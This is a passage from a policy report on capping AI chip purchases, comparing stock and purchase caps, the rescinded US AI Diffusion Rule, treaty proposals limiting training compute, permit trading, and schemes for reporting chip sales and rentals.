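| 10 years | Jean Zay, with lighter use at the end | 1,000,000 | Up to 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

A chip remains usable after its first owner retires it. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes how to run a language model with 70 billion parameters on second-hand data-centre GPUs. By March 2026 a used V100 cost $60, less than 1% of its original price, and a used A100 cost $1,900. Data centres phase out many of their GPUs after about three years, so each product cycle sends millions of them to the second-hand market. If the scheme counted only new chips, a buyer could build substantial capacity from old ones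 without using any of its allowance.

### Capping the stock instead

The alternative is to limit how much computing capacity a buyer may have at any one time. Its allowance for new purchases then depends on what it already owns:

permitted purchases = limit on the stock − capacity still in service

A stock limit sets the total computing power a buyer can own, but unlike a purchase cap, it doesn't restrict how fast the buyer reaches that total. With a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the buyer in the example could reach the limit in the first year and then buy more only when a chip retired or left its ownership. Its yearly output would stay at 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With a limit of 500,000, it could reach the purchase cap's fifth-year level immediately, if it could find the money and the chips.

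The stock limit fits the purpose better, but it requires more information. An overseer of stocks must start with an inventory of existing computing power, while an overseer of purchases can count only new ones. That inventory would be large, since the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

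A stock limit also gives owners a reason to report chips as scrapped while still running them in another building, because each scrapped chip entitles the owner to a new one. The overseer would have to see the chips destroyed, or trace them to a buyer and count them toward that buyer's stock. A purchase cap doesn't create this incentive, because scrapping a chip doesn't entitle the owner to buy another.

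### Newer chips do more

A barrel of diesel does the same work today as one did ten years ago. Different fuels vary in density, as the dispute over tons and barrels showed, but the differences are modest and do not grow. Chips, however, change quickly. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that peak speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled only about every five years and power consumption about every fifteen.

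A fixed cap on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power over time. At that rate, a chip sold in the fifth year is about seven times as fast as one sold in the first. A fixed cap on spending or electrical power also allows more computing power over time, because chip speed grows faster than price or power use. The table continues the example of the buyer who starts with 100,000 H100s, keeps every chip for five years and always buys the newest model. It assumes that the trends found by Del Sozzo and colleagues continue.

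| What the yearly cap holds constant | Fifth-year purchases (H100-equivalents) | Stock in the fifth year (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 700,000 | 1.65 million |
| Rated power of the chips | 580,000 | 1.45 million |
| Money spent | 400,000 | 1.1 million |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 500,000 |

Stating the cap in H100-equivalents or in total processing performance (TPP) removes most of the problem if the text specifies the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a popular measure of GPU progress mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

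Even a well-defined unit of peak speed measures only part of what a chip can do. Epoch AI reports in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's index of inference capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations per second leaves out.

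Owners can also get more computing power from chips they already have. Software updates have made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was, according to analysts cited by Fortune (2025). The hardware's peak speed is fixed, so the gain presumably comes from using more of that peak. A committee that counts sales would not record this gain, because no sale takes place.

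### Moving chips and telling them apart

In 2018, the smuggling tanker *Yuk Tung* took on about 7,600 tonnes of fuel worth $5.7 million, or roughly 75 cents a kilogram. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. At $30,000 each, 190 chips would be worth as much as the tanker's cargo. Even if each chip weighed 10 kilograms with its packaging, the shipment would weigh less than two tonnes and be worth about 4,000 times as much per kilogram as the fuel.

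For a cap, comparing shares of the allowance is more informative. Moving about a tenth of North Korea's yearly limit took a seagoing ship. A tenth of a cap of 100,000 H100s is 10,000 chips, which would weigh 100 tonnes on the same assumption and fit on one large cargo aircraft. With chips seven times as fast, the same capacity would weigh about 14 tonnes and fit on a lorry. The United States could estimate North Korea's imports by counting tankers at a handful of berths, but a similar count of vehicles would not work for chips, even allowing for the extra weight of complete servers.

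Using the chips is harder to hide than moving them because it takes a lot of electricity. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, so 10,000 of them would need around 7 megawatts for as long as they run.

Chips are easier to identify than oil. Once a smuggler pumps fuel into a storage tank, it mixes with legal fuel, and nobody can tell which barrels came from where. A chip remains a separate object throughout its life. If it has a serial number, an inspector who finds it in the wrong building can check who first bought it and where its reported transactions end. Serial numbers also help regulators avoid counting a chip twice when its owner rents it out, a problem that doesn't arise with oil.

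Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty on advanced chips whose first phase would introduce unique identifiers and a chip registry, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits. But the registry would have to track each chip through several owners for perhaps ten years, and Nvidia alone shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centres in 2023, according to *DumpsterCluster*.

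### Using chips without taking delivery

A country has to bring oil home to burn it, but a company can rent chips abroad and use them without importing them. For this reason, Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres has separate columns for owner and user. It gives SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a rival developer, as the user.

A committee could largely rely on customs records to track oil, but with chips those records would not show who benefits from them. Epoch AI combines such records with domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares reflect where the machines are, and developers anywhere in the world may be renting some of the American ones.

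Renting makes purchases a poor measure of use, but it gives the supplier more control than a sale does. Nobody can take back diesel once it has been delivered, whereas a cloud company keeps its chips, knows how many hours each customer has used and can end the service the same day. If a capped country rented all its computing power from abroad, the overseer could enforce the limit far more easily than the UN could enforce the one on oil. Enforcement would be harder where cloud companies do not report or customers rent through other companies.

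### Compared with fissile material

Enriched uranium and plutonium, which states use to make nuclear weapons, resemble AI chips more closely than oil does. Like chips, they are compact, valuable and durable, and have both civilian and military uses. Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are popular, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear experience.

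Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche challenged the comparison with nuclear arms control in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, in an essay that the Azerbaijani news site Minval republished in Russian. They argue that inspectors can track and count nuclear material far better than the components of AI. They add that governments built nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, whereas private companies are building AI faster than governments can regulate it. They also dispute that the nuclear system worked as well as its admirers suppose. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, but India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to acquire nuclear weapons and succeeded.

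Belfield, whose treaty proposal the essay mentions, had made the opposite case about chips two years earlier. He argued that the hardware behind the most advanced AI is detectable and countable, and has fewer manufacturers than nuclear technology. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have one to three.

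The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different things. AI's components include algorithms and finished models as well as chips, and anyone who has a model's files can copy them at almost no cost. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes the essay's observation that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful model that anyone may use and improve. This is a serious objection to a system meant to stop AI capabilities from spreading, but it has less force against a cap on chips, which nobody can copy.

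Chips are easier to count than fissile material but harder to detect. Inspectors can count chips exactly, but uranium passes through a plant as gas, powder and liquid, so they have to weigh and sample it and accept some measurement error. However, uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so instruments can recognise them through the wall of a container, while a chip that is switched off gives no such signal. The small number of chip manufacturers does not help an overseer much in finding missing chips. Belfield says his case would weaken if developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites, or if much better algorithms reduced the need for hardware.

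Nuclear arms control offers a closer model for the cap itself. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often treat as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Under arms-control treaties, states check that their rivals respect agreed limits, which may include limits on the number of weapons. A compute cap would need a numerical limit like those in arms-control treaties and detailed accounts like those used in IAEA checks. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, dealt with durable goods, and it limited the total number of warheads and launchers each side could deploy without setting a yearly quota for new ones.

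Chips differ most from uranium and weapons in their range of uses. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and does not fit rules designed for a narrow one. A country can give up highly enriched uranium and lose little besides the option of a bomb. But its banks, hospitals and universities use chips, so every country would have a reason to ask for a larger allowance, even if it had no interest in training a dangerous model.

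## Setting the cap and dividing it among buyers

A purchase cap needs a unit, a definition of which buyers it binds, a period, a level and a procedure for changing the level. The US government made all these choices in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, although the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it. Most treaty proposals with numerical limits apply them to training runs rather than to purchases. Other proposals would let companies trade permits, as they do in carbon markets.

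### The country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule a week before it left office. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists three tiers of countries. BIS would normally have approved exports to Tier 1, which was the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. It would normally have refused exports to Tier 3, which was China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others. Every other country, including India and Malta, was in Tier 2 and would have received a fixed allocation.

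The rule allocated each Tier 2 country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). A government that gave Washington certain assurances could get up to twice as much. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would have refused further licences.

Buyers could also obtain chips in two ways that did not count toward the country's allocation. Any company based outside Tier 3 could receive 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies that met strict security requirements could apply to become approved operators, with much larger allowances. A "national" operator had a limit in each country where it held approval, and the limit rose in steps until 2027. A "universal" operator had to be based in Tier 1 and had no fixed limit, but it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing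 power in countries outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American universal operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The table converts the fixed limits into H100-equivalents and into the computation that those chips could perform in a year at 40% utilisation.

| Allowance | TPP | H100-equivalents | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
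| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Country allocation with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| National operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

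The country allocation therefore did not limit how much computing power a country could acquire. Thirty unrelated companies placing small orders could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year allocation. Two national operators could have added 640,000 by 2027. A universal operator with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have placed 70,000 of them in a single Tier 2 country. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, had no limit at home. The rule would have steered growth toward companies that BIS had vetted, but it would not have capped the total for any country or for the world.

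Besides limiting quantities, BIS required approved operators to get its permission before training the largest closed models, those above 10²⁶ FLOP, outside Tier 1. A closed model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are kept secret by the developer.

The rule's country allocation was in practice a purchase cap with a three-year period, although it was worded as a limit on "cumulative installed base". BIS would have measured it by adding up the TPP it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025. Older chips would not have counted, and the rule had no stated deduction for chips that wore out. The limits for national operators were closer to a true limit on the stock of chips, because chips that failed or that the operator resold no longer counted.

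### Why Washington abandoned the rule

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. The formal rescission followed in November 2026.

According to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Commerce Department gave two main reasons for rescinding the rule. The rule burdened American companies and stifled innovation, the department argued, and it offended trading partners by giving them second-tier status. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD had also objected that the limits could push countries to buy from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily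 count on American suppliers.

The European Commission also welcomed the decision. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1, so Poland and sixteen others had the same allocation as any other Tier 2 country. The allocation also did not depend on population. India, with 1.4 billion people, and Malta, with about half a million, would each have received 50,000 H100s.

Mondaq notes that some AI companies also publicly supported the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), they praised it for limiting the spread of advanced AI technology to US adversaries. Existing controls on China had loopholes because a chip sold to a third country may be resold or rented to a Chinese company. The Trump administration shared this concern. The Vanguard USA reports that its rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips going to five former Tier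 2 countries where the administration sees a higher risk of diversion.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what a country would do after reaching its limit. If it went without more chips, the rule would have protected the American lead. If it bought Chinese chips, American companies would have lost sales and the US government would no longer have been able to track the hardware. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence about which would have happened.

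### The draft tiers of March 2026

In March 2026, reports emerged that the Commerce Department was drafting a replacement for the Diffusion Rule based on order size. The department denied that it was reviving the rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. For larger orders, the buyer would have needed authorisation before applying for a licence, and would have had to disclose its business activities and possibly admit American inspectors. An operator planning a cluster of 200,000 or more chips in one country would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, while its government negotiated security assurances. Recent licences for exports to the United Arab Emirates had required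 a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent at home. Tom's Hardware points out that applying the same terms elsewhere would double the cost of the chips, and that the tiers would have applied to close allies too.

The draft had no ceiling. Its top tier depended on what one company operated in one country, so a company could have stayed below that tier by building two clusters of 150,000 chips in neighbouring countries. Commerce sent the draft to other agencies for comment in late February, and it disappeared from the government's tracking system in mid-March. According to Tom's Hardware, a US official told Reuters that the draft had never gone beyond an early stage.

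### Choosing the buyer and the period

A country allocation still has to be divided among the companies in that country. The Diffusion Rule had no method for this, so a single large buyer could have used up the allocation before others applied. A limit on each company prevents this but gives companies a reason to split. For small orders, the rule dealt with splitting by counting all of a group's orders against its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group. A company with ten subsidiaries would still have been limited to 1,700 H100s a year. But ten independent companies could each buy 1,700 and rent them all to the same developer, so a limit on corporate groups also needs reports of rentals.

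The length of the period matters because companies order chips in large batches. Under a yearly limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a company building a data centre for 150,000 would have to leave a third of it empty until January. A three-year allocation lets it fill the building at once, but it may then have to wait until the next period to buy more. The longer period also lets buyers use their whole allocation in the first months, which defeats the purpose if the cap is meant to slow growth.

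The limits for national operators avoided this by rising each quarter during 2025 and 2026. They would have grown eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the capacity that chipmakers add. An operator that started at its limit and expanded at the industry's pace would have faced little constraint until the limit stopped rising in 2027, and would have reached it around the middle of that year.

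### Treaties that limit training runs

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti uses "cap" to mean a limit on training runs. His draft treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10²¹. States would also report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a term the draft does not define. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that the United States and the United Kingdom begin with national caps. They hoped most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no such treaty followed.

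The treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers and has no rule for converting other formats. This is a serious flaw because developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A government could therefore claim that a huge training run contained hardly any FLOP under the treaty's definition. Russia and China exploited a similar gap when they reported oil in tons under a cap set in barrels.

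Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, close this gap. They count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. Their agreement would have the following limits:

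- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring.
- Developers could keep using models that already existed, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had connections faster than 25 gigabits per second or worked together over a network. The chips' total memory would also have a limit, to make it harder to spread an illegal run over many small clusters.

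The cluster limit would make an illegal run on unmonitored chips too slow to be practical. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming they run at their full 16-bit speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, the run would take five years.

These agreements do not limit how many chips anyone may buy in a year. Under the rules proposed by Scher and colleagues, a company could buy a million H100s if it installed them in monitored facilities and used them only for permitted work, such as answering users' questions with existing models. A purchase cap limits the number of chips each buyer can acquire but lets them use those chips for training runs of any size.

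A ceiling on training runs is also easier to negotiate in one respect, because it is the same for everyone and governments do not have to agree on shares. They would still have to decide what happens to existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025 and would let their owners keep using them, which would preserve the lead of the countries that trained them. Miotti's treaty would also ban possessing and using such systems, with no exception for older ones.

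### Setting the level and changing it

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model, so it recommends a ceiling somewhat below the training compute of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the ceiling would cost about $1 million. People with similar fears have chosen very different ceilings. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty sets one of 10²⁴ FLOP, while another plan by Miotti and colleagues sets one of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher.

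Any fixed cap becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a faster fall. At threefold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²³ within two years to keep the same models out of reach. A purchase cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 11,000 over the same period, even without accounting for the chips buyers already own. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that training-compute thresholds may need very frequent updating.

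The proposals differ in how quickly their limits could be changed. Miotti's treaty has a yearly conference. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the chief administrator could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, subject to political approval after thirty days. The Diffusion Rule left allocations after 2027 to a yearly review by BIS and other US departments. In a treaty with many members, a yearly negotiation favours whoever benefits from the existing limit, because that limit stays in force if the talks fail. Under the Montreal Protocol's schedule of cuts, by contrast, the limits kept falling unless the members agreed to change them. A compute cap could include a similar schedule, though its drafters would have to guess how fast algorithms and chips will improve.

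The EU set its cap too high when it opened its carbon market in 2005. It handed out too many permits and their price crashed, as Joel Christoph recalls in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026). Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%, although other climate policies also contributed. Demand for AI chips has grown so fast that a loose cap may soon become tight. If purchases kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a cap at twice today's level would begin to bind after about nine months.

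### Dividing a fixed total among countries

Under a worldwide cap, governments would have to agree on a baseline, the measure by which they divide the total. The table divides a yearly total of 1 million H100-equivalents in three ways. The historical shares are Epoch AI's estimates of where AI compute has gone since 2022.

| Basis for the division | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
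| Historical share of AI compute | 720,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| Population | 40,000 | 170,000 | 790,000 |
| Equal share for each UN member | 5,200 | 5,200 | 990,000 |

The American share is 18 times as large if the cap is divided by history rather than by population, so the choice of baseline matters far more to each government than a modest change in the total. Dividing by history would make the American lead permanent and give China little reason to sign. Dividing by population or by country would require American companies to cut their purchases drastically, while countries with few data centres would receive chips they could not use. The United States never had to resolve this conflict in the Diffusion Rule, because it imposed the rule on other countries and exempted itself.

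A historical baseline also gives buyers a reason to stock up before the cap begins, because larger purchases now bring a larger allowance later. The drafters can prevent this by using figures from before the plan's announcement, but buyers can still keep using any chips they buy before the cap begins. The Diffusion Rule did not count anything exported before 2025, and companies had four months between its publication and the compliance date.

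### Trading permits

Letting buyers trade permits could reduce the conflict over shares. An authority issues a fixed number of permits, and holders can sell any they do not need. The initial allocation of permits then determines who pays whom, but in a competitive market the chips go to whoever values them most.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the proposal closest to a tradable purchase cap, "Plan A" by Larsen and colleagues (2026). Countries would agree to cap their total production of compute and robots. Companies would bid for permits to build them and could trade the permits freely, and the state would pay the revenue to its citizens. This would be harder to evade than a tax on existing hardware, because companies would have to buy a permit before building anything. An auction also avoids the need to set a baseline for each company within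 a country, since every company starts with no permits. But the countries would still have to agree on each national total.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a permit market for inference only. They leave training unrestricted because they fear that a limit on all AI computation would harm research. Their scheme is mainly meant to save energy and help smaller companies, but their model shows how a permit price affects a company's choices.

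In the model, a company gains from using more computation (x), but each extra unit helps less than the one before. A parameter k determines how fast the gains shrink, and each unit of computation costs a. The company chooses x to maximise:

utility = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

Without permits, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If permits trade at a price b, each unit of computation also uses up a permit that the company must buy or could have sold. This raises the total cost per unit to a + b and lowers the best choice to x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

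With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, for example, the company cuts its computation from 10 units to 7.1. If it received 10 free permits, it sells 2.9 and is better off than without the scheme. If it received 5, it buys 2.1 and is worse off. It breaks even at about 8.3 free permits.

Bornstein and Bedi present the reduction as a result of cap-and-trade, but it comes entirely from the permit price, which the model takes as given. The number of permits does not appear in the formula for x, so a tax equal to the permit price would have the same effect. In a real market, the price depends on how many permits exist. If every company were like the one in the example and received 10 permits, nobody would need to buy any, the price would fall to zero and computation would not fall. With 5 permits each, the price would rise to 0.03. The companies also could not all gain from trading, because every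 permit one company sells is a cost to the company that buys it.

Their method of handing out permits creates a further problem. Each company's free allowance is:

allowance = output × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor

A company's allowance is its output multiplied by a benchmark and an assistance factor. Output is the FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The regulator can adjust the assistance factor, for example to reward clean energy. A company that uses more computation therefore receives a larger allowance. If its output doubles while the benchmark tightens by 20%, its allowance grows by 60%. This method rewards efficiency, but it does not fix a total, and fixing a total is the main purpose of a cap. Bornstein and Bedi also describe giving each company a shrinking fraction of its past use. That would reduce the total but favour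 the companies that had used the most.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes permits for training runs. A regulator would define which runs are high-stakes, cap their total computation in each period and require developers to obtain permits, for example at auction. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier, and a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. He gives no figures for the multipliers, so the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

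Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP and costs $1 million, and two companies each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Company A has a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits and pays $80 million. Company B has weaker safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150 permits and pays $150 million. Company B would save $70 million by matching Company A's multiplier, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on better safeguards.

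The same example shows that the scheme caps estimated risk rather than computation. Suppose the regulator issues 230 permits, exactly enough for both runs. If Company B improves its multiplier to 0.8, it frees 70 permits, which developers with the same multiplier can use for another 8.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Total computation then rises by 44% with no new permits. Christoph intends this if the multipliers measure risk well. If they don't, good scores allow more training without making it safer. With millions of dollars at stake in each score, developers would also press evaluators for favourable ones. Christoph compares the multipliers to the risk weights in banking rules, which he says involve the same trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement.

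He acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. Requiring a permit for each chip would avoid this, but a seller cannot know how risky the buyer's future training runs will be. Risk weights therefore work better for a limit on training than for a limit on purchases.

### Hoarding and market power

Buyers may hoard permits to use later or to keep them from rivals. The Diffusion Rule made it difficult to hoard permits without placing matching orders, because a licence application had to include a purchase order, and BIS would generally have limited the licence to the quantity ordered. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused permits for later years, as carbon markets do, but their single-year model doesn't include saving.

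Saving permits does little harm in a carbon market, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted next year does about as much damage as a tonne emitted today. With computation, the danger may come from using a large amount at once. Under a scheme like Christoph's, a developer that saved permits for 10²⁶ FLOP each year could carry out a single run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years.

Letting buyers save purchase permits would also raise the maximum stock of chips they could hold. A buyer that acquires 100,000 H100-equivalents every year and keeps each for five years never has more than 500,000. If it instead saves its first four allowances, it can buy 500,000 in the fifth year and 100,000 in each of the next four, and would hold 900,000 in the ninth year. Permits that expire at the end of each period would prevent this.

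A large company could also buy permits just to keep smaller rivals from growing. This is a real risk because five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Both an auction and a free division based on past use would favour them, since they have the most money and have used the most compute. The model in *AI Cap-and-Trade* cannot show this effect because it assumes that no company can influence the price. Chipmakers could also profit from scarcity. If the authority gave permits away, Nvidia could charge more for the limited number of chips it was allowed to sell, whereas an auction would direct much of that gain to the state.

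A regulator could limit the share of permits that any corporate group may hold, and reserve some for small buyers. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exception protected small buyers, but chips bought under it did not count against the country allocation. Under a fixed total, the reserve has to come out of other buyers' share. If the total were 1 million H100-equivalents, 588 companies buying 1,700 each would use almost all of it.

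Trading also conflicts with one of the main reasons for a purchase cap, which is to keep any one developer from assembling enough chips for a very large training run. A carbon market works because it does not matter who emits a given tonne, whereas this goal depends on who holds the chips. A limit of about 16,000 H100s a year per buyer would keep a 10²⁷ FLOP run out of reach within any single year. But a developer that could buy the permits of five other companies would have 96,000 H100s in the first year and could complete the run in about ten months.

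## Reporting purchases and rentals

A committee can enforce a purchase cap only if it knows who has acquired how many chips. It can have the seller and the buyer separately report each large deal to it, and then check whether the two reports match. This exposes a false report by one side, but not a sale that both sides hide. No government appears to collect such paired reports for AI chips. The closest existing system is a US rule of November 2026, under which suppliers send BIS monthly reports on some chip shipments to five countries.

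### What a report contains

The US monthly reports already include most of the details that a cap would require. The table compares the details listed by National Law Review with the contents of a full transaction report.

| Detail | Use to the committee | In the US monthly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer | Shows whose allowance the deal uses | Yes |
| Ultimate owner of each | Adds up purchases by companies in one group | Yes |
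| Chip model, quantity and TPP | Converts the deal into the unit of the cap | Yes |
| Serial numbers | Identifies the same chips when an owner resells them | Not listed |
| Destination and end users | Assigns the chips to a country and tells inspectors where to look | Yes |
| Date | Assigns the deal to a year | Yes |

Serial numbers matter most for resales. If a company reports selling 2,000 H100s, the committee needs their serial numbers to check whether it already has those chips on record, because the model name and quantity are not enough.

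A cap also requires earlier notice than BIS asks for. US suppliers report by the first business day of the month after the transaction, but one delivery can exceed a buyer's whole yearly allowance, so a report filed afterwards couldn't stop it. The seller would have to notify the committee before shipping the chips, and the buyer would then confirm their arrival.

### Comparing the seller's report with the buyer's

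Suppose each company may buy 10,000 H100s a year and Company C has already used its allowance. A chipmaker sells to Companies A and B, and Company A secretly resells some of its chips to Company C.

| Deal | Seller's report | Buyer's report | Chips that changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker to Company A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chipmaker to Company B | 8,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Company A to Company C | None | None | 3,000 |

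The reports on Company B's purchase differ by 2,000 chips, so the committee asks both sides for delivery papers. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a shipment still on its way when Company B filed its report. If the papers show that all 8,000 chips arrived, Company B has understated its purchase. With the chipmaker's list of serial numbers, the committee also knows which 2,000 chips to look for.

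The sale to Company C produces no mismatch because neither side reported it. The committee's records show Company A with 10,000 chips when it has only 7,000. Checking the reports against the chipmaker's output would not help, since every chip that left the factory is recorded under its first buyer. Someone would have to visit Company A and count its chips to find the discrepancy. If the chipmaker had sold 3,000 chips without reporting the sale, accurate production records would reveal the gap.

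The rules can make this kind of collusion more expensive by giving sellers credit for the resales they report, much as the Montreal Protocol subtracts a country's exports from its consumption. If reporting a resale restored 3,000 chips to Company A's allowance, hiding it would lose Company A the right to buy 3,000 new chips, and Company C would have to compensate it for that. The committee should grant the credit only after Company C has confirmed the purchase and the chips count against Company C's allowance. Otherwise Company A could invent resales to buy more chips.

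### Counting rentals

A rental report needs the same details, plus the start and end dates and whether the customer may rent the chips onward. To avoid counting a chip twice, the committee can move it from the owner's account to the customer's:

capacity counted = chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

A cloud company that owns 20,000 H100s and rents 12,000 of them to a developer would count as having 8,000. The developer would count as having 12,000, and the total would stay at 20,000.

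The length of the rental is harder to deal with. A yearly cap charges a purchase once, although the buyer can use the chips for five years or more. If the committee charged a rental in full every year, a customer that rented 10,000 chips for five years would use up 50,000 of its allowance, five times as much as a company that bought them. A charge in proportion to time would treat the two alike:

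allowance used = chips rented × rental period ÷ service life

If rentals count against the allowance in proportion to their length, and chips last five years, renting 10,000 chips for one year would use 2,000 of the allowance. But a customer with an allowance of 100,000 could rent 500,000 H100s for one year, while a company buying 100,000 a year would not own that many until its fifth year. Counting rentals this way therefore requires a separate limit on how many chips a customer may use at once.

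### US plans for reports on computing clusters

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs and computing clusters. Developers had to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies that acquired, built or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

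The order did not specify the bit length of those operations. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s with 8-bit numbers, or about 100,000 with 16-bit numbers.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule under the order that would have required US companies to send a notice every quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or acquiring a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do so within six months. The proposal raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version of the rule.

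Neither text would have given a committee the records that a purchase cap requires. Under the order's definition, a company could have owned 160,000 H100s, split evenly among four separate data centres, without having a reportable cluster, at least if it counted operations of 8 bits or more. Chipmakers did not have to report their sales, so BIS could not have checked a company's notice against one from its supplier.

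### The November 2026 rule on remote access

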